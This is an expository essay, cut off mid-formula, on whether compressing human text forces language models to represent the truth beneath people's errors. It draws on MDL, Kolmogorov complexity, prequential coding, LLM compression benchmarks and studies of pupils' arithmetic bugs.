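# Is an accurate world model the shortest description of human text? The compression argument for truth in language models

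## Prediction as compression

A language model is a program that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train the model on a large body of writing by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens people actually wrote. Predicting text this way is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and the compression argument for truth starts from this equivalence.

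Human writing mixes accurate statements with mistaken ones. According to the compression argument, the shortest description of all of it would represent reality once and then add the processes by which people get reality wrong. A model that compresses well enough might therefore come to represent truths that many of its sources missed. The main rebuttal is that popular misconceptions also have short descriptions, because millions of people repeat them in much the same form. Judging between the two requires measuring how much description a fact, an error and a model each need, which information theory measures in bits.

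### Code length and cross-entropy

If a predictor gives an event probability p, the event's code length is −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/8 has a code length of 3 bits, because three binary digits are enough to identify one of eight equally likely outcomes. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, an event with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about 10. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the code length of a passage is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens. Gallistel, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, a short introduction for psychologists, points out that Samuel Morse understood the idea intuitively when he gave the letter "e" a single dot. Because probabilities must sum to one, a predictor that shortens the codes for some messages must lengthen the codes for others.

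Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average code length per token. Suppose that three quarters of the people who complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write Canberra, and one quarter write Sydney. A predictor that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 needs 0.81 bits on average, and one that splits them evenly needs 1 bit. A predictor that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 needs 1.67 bits, because it assigns a long code to Sydney, which a quarter of the writers choose. Loss is therefore lowest for the predictor that matches the writers' error rate, and highest for the one that gives the correct answer the most probability. The minimum of 0.81 bits is the entropy of the source, and no predictor can average less unless earlier text contains evidence about which city the writer will name. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which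 is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits.

### Arithmetic coding

Nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit, but arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, allows code lengths such as 0.81 bits by encoding a whole message at once. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides it among the possible second symbols, and so on. At the end she sends a short binary fraction that identifies the final piece.

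Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, encode the four letters AIXI as an example. Their toy model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first letter narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify the word. The receiver runs the same model to compute the same intervals, and recovers each letter in turn by checking which interval the binary number falls in.

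The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability p of the whole message. Identifying an interval of that width takes at most two bits more than −log₂ p, however long the message is. So a language model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is almost exactly the size of the compressed file.

The equivalence also holds in reverse, since any compressor defines a predictor that gives high probability to continuations that add little to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used the ordinary file compressor gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs. The procedure generated completions, but they were incoherent and much noisier than those of a large language model.

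### Counting the model as well

All of this assumes that the receiver already has the model. The receiver can't decode anything without it, so a full count has to include the bits needed to describe it. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model M in L(M) bits, then uses M to describe the data D in L(D|M) bits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total, L(M) + L(D|M). Jorma Rissanen developed the principle from 1978 onwards, and Peter Grünwald published a book on it in 2007.

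One model of a list of yes-or-no answers might need no description and encode each answer in 1 bit, while another might take 500 bits to describe and encode each answer in 0.8 bits. The first model is better for 1,000 answers, with a total of 1,000 bits against 1,300, but the second is better for 10,000, with 8,500 bits against 10,000. They break even at 2,500 answers. In general, according to Gallistel, the number of bits needed to describe a model grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the number needed to encode the data grows in proportion to it. More data therefore justifies a more complex model, if the added complexity captures real structure.

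MDL compares the models in a given set, whereas Kolmogorov complexity allows every program. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts on a fixed universal computer. Choosing a different computer changes the values by at most a constant. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. No program can compute K for every string, so a compressed file gives only an upper bound on K.

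K also ignores running time, which matters for anything that has to be trained. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small random seed into a long sequence. The program and seed together are a short description of the output. Yet if the generator is cryptographically secure, no predictor that runs in a feasible time can compress the output to any useful degree. The shortest description of some data may therefore be very different from the shortest one a neural network could use.

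Conditional description length is the number of extra bits needed to describe one thing once another is available. In Kolmogorov's version, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For example, an answer sheet for 1,000 true-or-false questions, with no pattern in the answers, takes about 1,000 bits to describe. A second sheet that differs from the first in ten places also takes about 1,000 bits on its own, but someone who has the first sheet needs only the ten positions. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten places out of 1,000, so the positions take about 78 bits to describe. The compression argument depends on savings of this kind, with the truth as the first sheet and a mistaken text as the second. However, the saving is the same in both directions, so someone who starts with the mistaken sheet can also describe the correct one in about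 78 bits.

### Prequential coding

For neural networks, a naive two-part code can be much longer than the data encoded without a network. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives an example using the labels of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A sender who treats all ten digits as equally likely needs 199,000 bits for the labels. A sender who transmits a good network as a list of 32-bit numbers needs more than 8.6 million bits before sending any labels.

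Prequential coding, which A. P. Dawid introduced in 1984, avoids listing the weights. Alice has the images and the labels, and Bob has only the images. Both start with the same untrained network, training procedure and random seed. Alice encodes the first batch of labels with the uniform code, because the network is still untrained. Bob decodes the batch, and both train their copies of the network on it. Alice then uses the improved network to encode the next batch in fewer bits, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. He can then train the same final network without receiving any weights from Alice. On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier reached a total of 4,100 bits, about 2% of the uniform code's length, with a network that classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the prequential total was 45,300 bits, against 166,000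 for the uniform code and more than 428 million for listed weights.

The same method separates learning from memorizing. A large network can reach 100% accuracy on training images whose labels are random. Blier and Ollivier prove that, except with very small probability, no code can describe such labels in appreciably fewer bits than the uniform code. Fitting the labels perfectly therefore does not appreciably shorten their description once the bits needed to describe the network are counted.

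To estimate how much of a prequential total belongs to the model, researchers usually subtract the code length of the same data under the final, fully trained network. The remainder is the excess code length from before the network had learned. On a plot of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues use this estimate, as does *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). Finzi and colleagues describe the split as heuristic, and a more rigorous method of theirs typically gives smaller numbers, though the two correlate well across datasets. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support the estimate with a proof that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. In their image-classification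 experiments, the excess also tracked the gap between training error and test error, with correlations above 0.9. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the prequential total bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only after one adds the length of the learning algorithm, which for a neural network is a fairly short program.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested large language models directly as compressors. They took a gigabyte each of text (the start of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia), greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut it all into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They compressed the pieces by arithmetic coding, using predictions from several models, including Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, both trained mainly on text. For comparison, they ran the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, the image format PNG and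 the audio format FLAC. They also trained small transformers, networks of the same general type as the large models, on the first tenth of the Wikipedia text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. Its figures for the conventional compressors are for whole files, not pieces.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
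| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla shrank the text to about a twelfth of its size, and it beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than its results table does, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.) For the last column, Delétang and colleagues added the size of the model, which for Chinchilla is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, to the compressed size of one gigabyte of text. The small transformer then has the smallest total. Larger models did better on larger datasets, but for each dataset there was a size beyond which further parameters added more to the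 total than they saved. Dividing Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes by its advantage over LZMA2 gives a break-even point of roughly a terabyte of text. Listing weights at full length overstates what a model contains, as the MNIST figures show, and Delétang and colleagues say that prequential coding would give better totals. They did not run it because it would have meant training the large models during both encoding and decoding.

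A second reason for caution about the text figure is that Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its success may come from training on the same sentences. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models on material dated from 2017 to 2023, comparing text from before and after each model's training cutoff. LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia and BBC news about equally well up to 2020. After that, LLaMA, whose training data ends around 2020, got worse quickly, while Llama 2 continued to compress news well until its own cutoff in September 2022. A model trained on no text about an event needs more bits to encode a report of it. This suggests that low code lengths depend partly on knowledge of the world, although familiarity with particular wordings would produce some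 of the same effect. Li and colleagues also found that every model they tried failed to compress images and audio, so the result of Delétang and colleagues on those data may not hold for language models in general.

### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression requires knowledge, better compressors should answer more questions correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding and mathematics. They measured code length in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, and they used recently published text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight-line fit had a typical error of about 3 percentage points. On TriviaQA,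 which consists of factual trivia questions, the correlation was −0.95. Correlations were much weaker when the text did not match the skill, for instance when they compared bits per character on computer code with scores on general knowledge.

This is good evidence that better compression correlates with more correct answers. It is weaker evidence on this report's question, because none of the 12 benchmarks focuses on popular misconceptions. On most trivia questions the common answer in the training text is also the true one, so a model that learned only the common answer would score well.

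In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation between compression and coding ability. They did find one when they used a wider set of tasks and gave every model a little extra training to answer in the same format. This relation was logarithmic, and they suggest that the earlier straight line was the tail of this curve.

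The strongest recent support comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing what comes out of "training a compressor", and proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics was at about 0.76.

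But loss describes only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss forecasts how strong a model will be after the first stage but does not depend on the second. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), relays Kaplan's examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a constant perplexity still rises about half as fast as frontier capability.

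A model can also achieve a low loss by using the preceding text instead of facts stored in its weights. Once a document has stated a fact, repeating it takes few bits to encode, because the model can predict the repetition without having stored the fact. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same books with the same number of tokens, varying only how much preceding text each model could see. Scores on questions that the models had to answer from memory peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows.

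### What the training loss leaves out

In the two-part code, the training loss is L(D|M), so a standard training run minimizes that term but not L(M). The claim that the shortest description of human text is a single account of reality plus a set of errors concerns the sum of both terms.

Other features of training limit the model indirectly. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, which limits how much the weights can hold but doesn't penalize using capacity within that limit. They also stop training eventually, so the model may never learn a pattern that helps with very few passages. Many add weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Blier and Ollivier note that this acts like a Gaussian prior, and a prior over weights corresponds to a code for them. But this code uses fewer bits for smaller numbers, and a network with small weights need not be a short program.

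Ordinary training comes closest to counting the model's own length when it uses each passage only once. The sum of the losses over such a run is a prequential code length for the training text, which includes the extra bits needed while the model is still learning. But each training step only lowers the loss on the current passages and doesn't account for the bits this adds to the model. A misconception that occupies otherwise idle weights and helps predict a few thousand forum posts lowers the loss, however much it would add to the length of a program.

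## The argument that reality plus errors is the shortest description

In several public appearances in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that a good enough predictor of text has to learn about the world behind the text. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance, Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. The statistics of text come from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, so compressing those statistics requires working out what produces them. A network that had done this might even extrapolate to what a person with more insight than anyone in its training data would do.

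In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever discussed the same idea with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he told Huang that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", which is a projection of the world. His main example, in Alan Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel in which the model has to predict the culprit's name when the detective announces it on the last page. A reader with ten suspects and no idea who did it needs 3.3 bits for the name, while one who has followed the clues needs close to none. Understanding the plot therefore saves at most about 3.3 bits, while the rest of the novel takes a few hundred thousand, mostly for vocabulary, grammar and style. A model can thus reach a low loss on detective novels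 long before it can solve them.

Sutskever also pointed out that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. Information about the visible world is sparse in text, but a network trained on trillions of words can learn it.

Later that year, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Sutskever used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why unsupervised learning, which uses data without correct answers attached, helps with tasks that were not part of the training. Suppose X and Y are two large files. A good compressor should do at least as well compressing them together as separately, because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The saving, K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y), measures the structure that the files share. Sutskever argued that stronger compressors find more of this shared structure and that large neural networks approximate the ideal compressor, according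 to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He conceded that one can also explain GPT models without compression, as programs that learn which text tends to follow which.

A large collection of web pages and an accurate encyclopedia both depend on how the world is, so a description of the world would shorten both. But web pages also share structure with a collection of old wives' tales, and a description of that structure would shorten both of those too. Arguing from shared structure to truth therefore requires further premises about how people make errors.

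Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* that predicting which mistake a person will make is harder than making it. He compares the predictor to an actress who has to guess her character's errors but needn't be as error-prone herself. In the comments, he explains that he was answering people who think AI trained to imitate human text can't exceed the intelligence shown in that text. One critic objected that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what the loss function would ideally reward. The critic also thought that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process behind it, and that predicting someone's random errors is like predicting lottery numbers.

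### The babel objection

Unlike Yudkowsky's actress, who has one character to study, a language model learns from millions of authors who contradict each other. This worried a commenter on *The Limit of Language Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that if language reflects reality, a program that models language also models reality. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. In the limit, a predictor could draw inferences that are implicit in human knowledge but that nobody has drawn yet. The commenter replied that the input is "a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions", and that training on it might produce only a model of the nonsense on the internet.

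The essay's author answered that a lot of text, such as log files and research papers, reports facts, and that style often separates fact from fiction. This answer is fair for fiction but weaker for misconceptions, because people who hold them write in the same factual style as everyone else. The example about dogs has a similar weakness, since it works only where most people are right. The author also conceded that human writing may fit many possible worlds besides ours.

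*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows that contradictions alone don't stop a network from learning coherent accounts. Its example is an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, every article by a single writer and without author labels, and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type writer, 33% with a B-type writer, and 36% only with a writer who believes everything. A simple classifier identified the type of writer with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article.

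So the network had learned to infer who was writing, because that helps to predict the rest of the article. But it had learned A and B about equally well, and it couldn't have learned from the data which was true. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a language model as a whole to hold any belief if it was trained on authors who contradict each other. A full answer to the babel objection therefore needs some asymmetry between truth and error, and the compression argument is an attempt to find one in description length.

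### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards short code lengths.
2. Training actually finds short descriptions, including ones that take a lot of working out.
3. Most errors are cheap to describe once the truth is available, because a mistaken statement usually differs from a correct one in only a few respects.
4. Errors are so varied that no false account of the world would describe the same text as cheaply.
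5. There is enough text for the savings to exceed the cost of describing the true account.

If all five hold, training produces a model that contains an accurate world model, meaning a part that represents how things are rather than what people say about them. The trained model also contains error processes, the rules or random procedures that turn correct beliefs into wrong ones.

It is close to a mathematical fact that training rewards short code lengths, although the loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe the model. It is much less certain that training finds short descriptions. At the Simons Institute, Sutskever described neural networks as small computers. He described gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to lower the loss, as a search through the programs those computers can run. But a short program can exist that no feasible search would find. One of Yudkowsky's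 commenters gave the example of web pages that explain encryption by printing a huge number followed by its prime factors. A perfect predictor of such pages would have to factor the number, and the commenter saw no reason to think that a realistic model could become that good. In a later interview with Patel, Sutskever said he thought models generalize much worse than people.

A description that contains the truth can be short because errors take few bits to describe once the truth is given. The premise that errors are varied is supposed to explain why no other description is as short, but popular misconceptions cast doubt on that premise.

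The premise about the amount of text is a matter of breaking even, as with any two-part code.

### Three conclusions

People who accept the premises may still draw conclusions of different strengths. The weakest is that the model represents the truth, meaning that it can compute the right answers from something in its parameters. A stronger conclusion is that the model also distinguishes the truth from what people say, so something inside it marks one account as true and the others as opinions. The strongest is that the model states the truth when asked.

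A commenter on *The Limit of Language Models* described how a model could use an accurate picture of the world to write something false. Suppose someone asks the model about a physics experiment that nobody has carried out. The model works out the true laws of physics and uses them to predict what humans would write about the results. If humans would misinterpret the results, a good predictor writes the misinterpretation. Another commenter wondered what process could make a language model a better map of the world rather than a better map of the language in its training data.

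A predictor also may not need to distinguish truth from opinion. It needs to identify which account an author is following, but it can keep several accounts without marking any as true, as the network trained on the encyclopedia did. Levinstein and Herrmann, however, argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that in many contexts we should expect systems to track the truth because doing so helps them accomplish other goals. They regard the question of whether language models have beliefs as largely empirical.

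Sutskever told Huang that a language model predicts how a random piece of text on the internet would continue, and that a truthful and helpful assistant "requires additional training".

### A worked example

Suppose the data consist of 100,000 answers to questions that each ask for the product of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible questions. The sender and receiver both have the questions, so only the answers need encoding. The largest product is 9,801, so writing out one answer takes about 13 bits, and writing out all 100,000 takes about 1.3 million bits.

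One answer in ten is wrong. The sender can describe the right answers with a table of all 8,100 products, which takes about 105,000 bits, or with a program that multiplies. The program's length depends on the programming language, but 1,000 bits (125 characters) is a reasonable guess.

Either way, she also has to indicate which answers are wrong. The selector is the information that identifies which statements come from the true account and which from a false one. Marking an answer as correct takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and marking it as wrong takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits. The average is 0.469 bits per answer, or 46,900 bits for the whole set. A language model doesn't write out a list of marks, but the same bits are added to its loss, as happens when some writers name Sydney as Australia's capital.

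The cost of the wrong answers themselves depends on how people go wrong. If they write down random numbers, each of the 10,000 wrong answers takes 13 bits, which adds 130,000. (Real slips would take somewhat less, since a wrong answer is often close to the right one.)

Suppose instead that every wrong answer comes from someone who forgets to carry. To work out 27 × 14, this person multiplies 7 by 4, writes down the 8 and forgets the 2, and so gets 88 instead of 108 for 27 × 4. Adding 270 gives 358, when the right answer is 378. Given the multiplication program, the sender can describe this habit as a small change to it, in perhaps 200 bits, and every wrong answer then follows from the question. (This ignores products such as 11 × 12, which involve no carrying, so that both methods agree.)

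| Description | Right answers | Selector | Wrong answers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, with random errors listed | 105,000 | 46,900 | 130,000 | about 282,000 |
| Multiplication rule, with random errors listed | 1,000 | 46,900 | 130,000 | about 178,000 |
| Multiplication rule, with a dropped-carry rule | 1,000 | 46,900 | 200 | about 48,000 |

The true rule makes the description 104,000 bits shorter than the table does. Compared with writing out every answer in full, the rule saves enough bits to make up for its own length within about 90 answers, even with random errors. With 80% random errors, it still shortens the description from 1.3 million bits to about 1.11 million. At that error rate, if the questions came up at random, about 690 of the 8,100 products would have no correct answer anywhere in the data, and the rule would give the right answer to those too. A compressor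 could therefore come to represent truths that all of its sources missed.

Trained networks can do something similar with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. *To grok or not to grok* found that a network can memorize the corrupted answers in its training data and still get every new question right. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that models recover the rule internally even when about 80% of the training answers are wrong, although fitting the wrong answers suppresses the rule.

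The wrong answers in both *To grok or not to grok* (2023) and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) were noise, so no rule could have compressed them. Multiplication is also an unusually favorable case for the argument, because a short program generates all 8,100 correct products. No such program generates the capitals of the world's countries or the dates of battles, so a model has to store something closer to a table, where a wrong entry takes about as many bits as a right one.

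The dropped-carry rule is also worth including. It takes 200 bits to state and saves 13 each time someone forgets to carry, so it shortens the description after 16 such mistakes. A good compressor of these data therefore contains a false method of multiplication alongside the true one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) starts from the same contrast between random and coherent errors but, after testing it on trained models, treats compression as a motivation rather than a mechanism the experiments measured.

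Neither rule has much advantage over the other. If 90% of the answers dropped the carry and only 10% were right, the last row of the table would have the same total, because the description would still need both rules and the selector would be just as long. As with the two answer sheets, the sender could start from either rule, so the fact that errors depend on the truth doesn't by itself give the true rule an advantage. If the 90% were random errors instead, the true rule would be the only one worth including.

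Once both rules are in place, the selector accounts for 46,900 of the 48,100 bits, so the best way to shorten the description further is to predict who will forget to carry. Suppose 100 pupils gave 1,000 answers each, and ten always forget. Marking pupils instead of answers takes about 47 bits, and the total falls to about 1,250. A language model could get most of this reduction by recognizing the pupil from the first few answers on the page, much as Andreas's network recognized its authors. It would then complete 27 × 14 with 358 for a pupil who forgets to carry and 378 for one who doesn't, and its loss would be lower than that of a model that always multiplied correctly.

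## Errors as departures from the truth

The pupil who forgets to carry can be described briefly because he does almost everything else correctly. The third premise of the compression argument is that most errors are like his. Whether this is true depends on which kinds of falsehood people write.

### Dependent errors and free-standing falsehoods

Some falsehoods, called dependent errors, take far fewer bits to describe to someone who already knows the truth about the same subject. Free-standing falsehoods take nearly as many bits whether or not the person knows the truth.

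Copying slips are dependent errors. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 birth years from the past thousand years, at 10 bits each, and a copyist swaps the last two digits in 100 of them, so that 1879 becomes 1897. Describing his copy takes about 100,000 bits on its own but only about 800 given the original, nearly all of them to identify which entries he changed. Misreadings work much the same way. Rounding takes even fewer bits, since one instruction ("round to the nearest thousand") covers every entry in a table.

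One free-standing falsehood is the composer Dag Henrik Esrum-Hellerup, who had an entry in the 1980 edition of the *New Grove* dictionary of music but never existed. A reader who knows the real history of Danish music could guess a few things about him, but not his invented works and dates. Knowing that history still shortens the description of the entry a little, so the distinction between free-standing falsehoods and departures from the truth is one of degree.

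Astrology contains both kinds. Astronomy greatly shortens the description of an astrologer's table of planetary positions, but not of the claim that people born under Scorpio are secretive. For the distinction to be useful, "the truth" has to mean how things are apart from what people say about them, which is also what a world model represents. If it meant a complete description of the world, it would include every astrology book ever printed. Astrology would then need no further description, and every published falsehood would be a dependent error.

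An urban legend built on a real event is harder to classify. In February 1935 the *New York Times* reported that some boys had pulled an alligator out of a sewer in Harlem. In the legend, families flush baby alligators down the toilet, and a colony of blind white ones lives under the city. The real event supplies the city, the animal and the sewer, but a sender would still have to add the pets, the colony and the color. If the legend takes 400 bits on its own, having the newspaper report might save 100, which would leave the legend mostly free-standing. Given one telling of the legend, however, a second takes very few bits, so the legend itself shortens the retellings more than any other text does.

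Outdated scientific theories can share much of their structure with the truth even when they look like complete rivals to it. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the center, is an example. In it, each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose center moves along a larger circle. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the center of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun, because the epicycle is a copy of the Earth's own orbit. One can therefore derive most of Ptolemy's system from the modern one by moving the viewpoint to the Earth and adding some rules for building motions out of circles. Ptolemy didn't arrive at his system by distorting the true one, but the definition concerns only how many bits one account saves in describing the other.

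### Bugs in subtraction

The most thorough studies of dependent errors concern school arithmetic. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, whenever a column added up to more than nine, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of a school year, his teacher believed he did arithmetic at random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191. The rightmost column makes 13, so he wrote 1. The next makes 9, the third makes 17, so he wrote 1 again, and the last makes 3.

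An answer of this size takes about 13 bits to encode, and knowing that the correct answer is 4,803 hardly reduces that. Knowing the correct procedure does reduce it, because the boy's method differs from the correct one in one step. So the truth that helps compress errors often has to include the way to work out an answer as well as the answer itself.

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) presents a program called BUGGY. It represents the correct procedure as a network of small steps and models a pupil's faulty procedure, or "bug", as a small change to that network. Burton's successor program, DEBUGGY, searches automatically for the bug or combination of bugs that best reproduces a pupil's answers. *Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987) traces DEBUGGY's library of bugs to a 15-question subtraction test taken by 1,325 pupils, which yielded 110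 single bugs and 20 compound ones.

*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives a typical example. To subtract 117 from 305, a pupil has to borrow for the units column. The tens column contains a zero, so she borrows from the hundreds and should then change the zero to a nine. A pupil with the bug Borrow-Across-Zero skips that step and gets 98 instead of 188. The bug also predicts that she will subtract 117 from 315 correctly. These predictions are much stronger than a prediction that she will have trouble with zeros, because they specify every digit of her answers.

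VanLehn ran DEBUGGY on 1,147 subtraction tests. There were no errors at all in 112 of them, and 239 contained only slips. DEBUGGY found one or more bugs in 375, about a third of the total, and could not analyze the other 421. When it succeeded, the saving was large. Twenty answers of three digits take about 200 bits to write out, while picking one bug from a list of 103, the number in the library when VanLehn finished his first round of analysis, takes under 7. (The list takes bits too, but one list serves every pupil.)

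The unexplained tests don't show that the rest of the errors were free-standing. VanLehn attributes most of the failures to pupils who made too many slips for the program to identify a pattern. In a study of 134 pupils, DEBUGGY failed on 33%, but analysis by hand reduced the failures to 8%. However, an analyst can see patterns that aren't there, and VanLehn admits that he hoped to find certain bugs. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, say that diagnostic programs of this type fail on about half of the children analyzed. Orey suggests that one reason is that children learn while they work, so the answers of a pupil who changes methods during a test can look random.

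A long enough list of bugs would also match some pupils by accident, but Brown and VanLehn (1980) argue in *Repair Theory* that this is very unlikely because a bug has to generate the answers to an entire test. VanLehn later found better evidence by building a program that learns subtraction from textbook lessons and makes mistakes of its own. To describe its mistakes, he had to add 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's list, and when he ran DEBUGGY on the children's tests again, six of them turned up. But his learning program generated only 25 of the 76 bugs that DEBUGGY found in the children's work, along with 24 others that no child in the sample had.

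### How stable the bugs were

Brown and Burton's metaphor suggests that a pupil's bug, like a bug in a computer program, stays until someone fixes it. To test this, VanLehn gave 67 pupils two matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Only three had the same bugs on both tests and no changes except slips. Another twelve got stuck at the same points both times but didn't always respond in the same way. For thirteen more, the sticking points appeared or disappeared.

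Repair theory, which Brown and VanLehn developed to explain where bugs come from, accounts for the twelve. A pupil who has missed or forgotten part of the procedure reaches an impasse, a step she can't carry out. She then improvises, perhaps by skipping the step or borrowing from a different column. If she improvises differently next time, one bug replaces another. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that the theory predicted this "bug migration" before anyone had found evidence of it. Other bugs last, and some pupils had the same one six months later. In one study, 49% of third graders had stable bugs, compared with 27% of fourth graders and 13% of fifth graders.

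Instability makes the description of these errors slightly longer. VanLehn's test had seven columns that required borrowing from a zero. If a pupil chose among three equally likely repairs each time, recording her choices would take about 11 bits. Her answers would still take far fewer bits to describe than the 200 for the whole sheet.

Some bugs depend on the lessons as well as on the truth, which is a more serious problem for the compression argument. Six of the 375 pupils always borrowed from the leftmost column, even when they should have borrowed from the next one. VanLehn attributes this to textbooks introducing borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column is also the leftmost. Both rules fit all of those examples, and the false rule is at least as short as the true one, so training a compressor only on those pages would not favor the true rule.

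An incorrect procedure can be simpler than the correct one. In the most common set of bugs, which 103 pupils had, the only bug was subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which was on top. A pupil with this bug answers 235 for 342 − 117 instead of 225. This method can be described briefly given the correct one, but it is also shorter than the correct one because it involves no borrowing.

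Another limitation of BUGGY's list is that people had to write it. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that instead infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil has combined basic skills incorrectly. A language model would have to do something similar, since nobody gives it a list of bugs.

### The symmetry objection

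Suppose that most errors do turn out to be dependent. A compressor could still start from an error and derive the truth, as with the two answer sheets. A theorem of Kolmogorov and Levin, known as the symmetry of algorithmic information, generalizes this. If t is a true account and e a false one, then

K(t) + K(e|t) ≈ K(e) + K(t|e),

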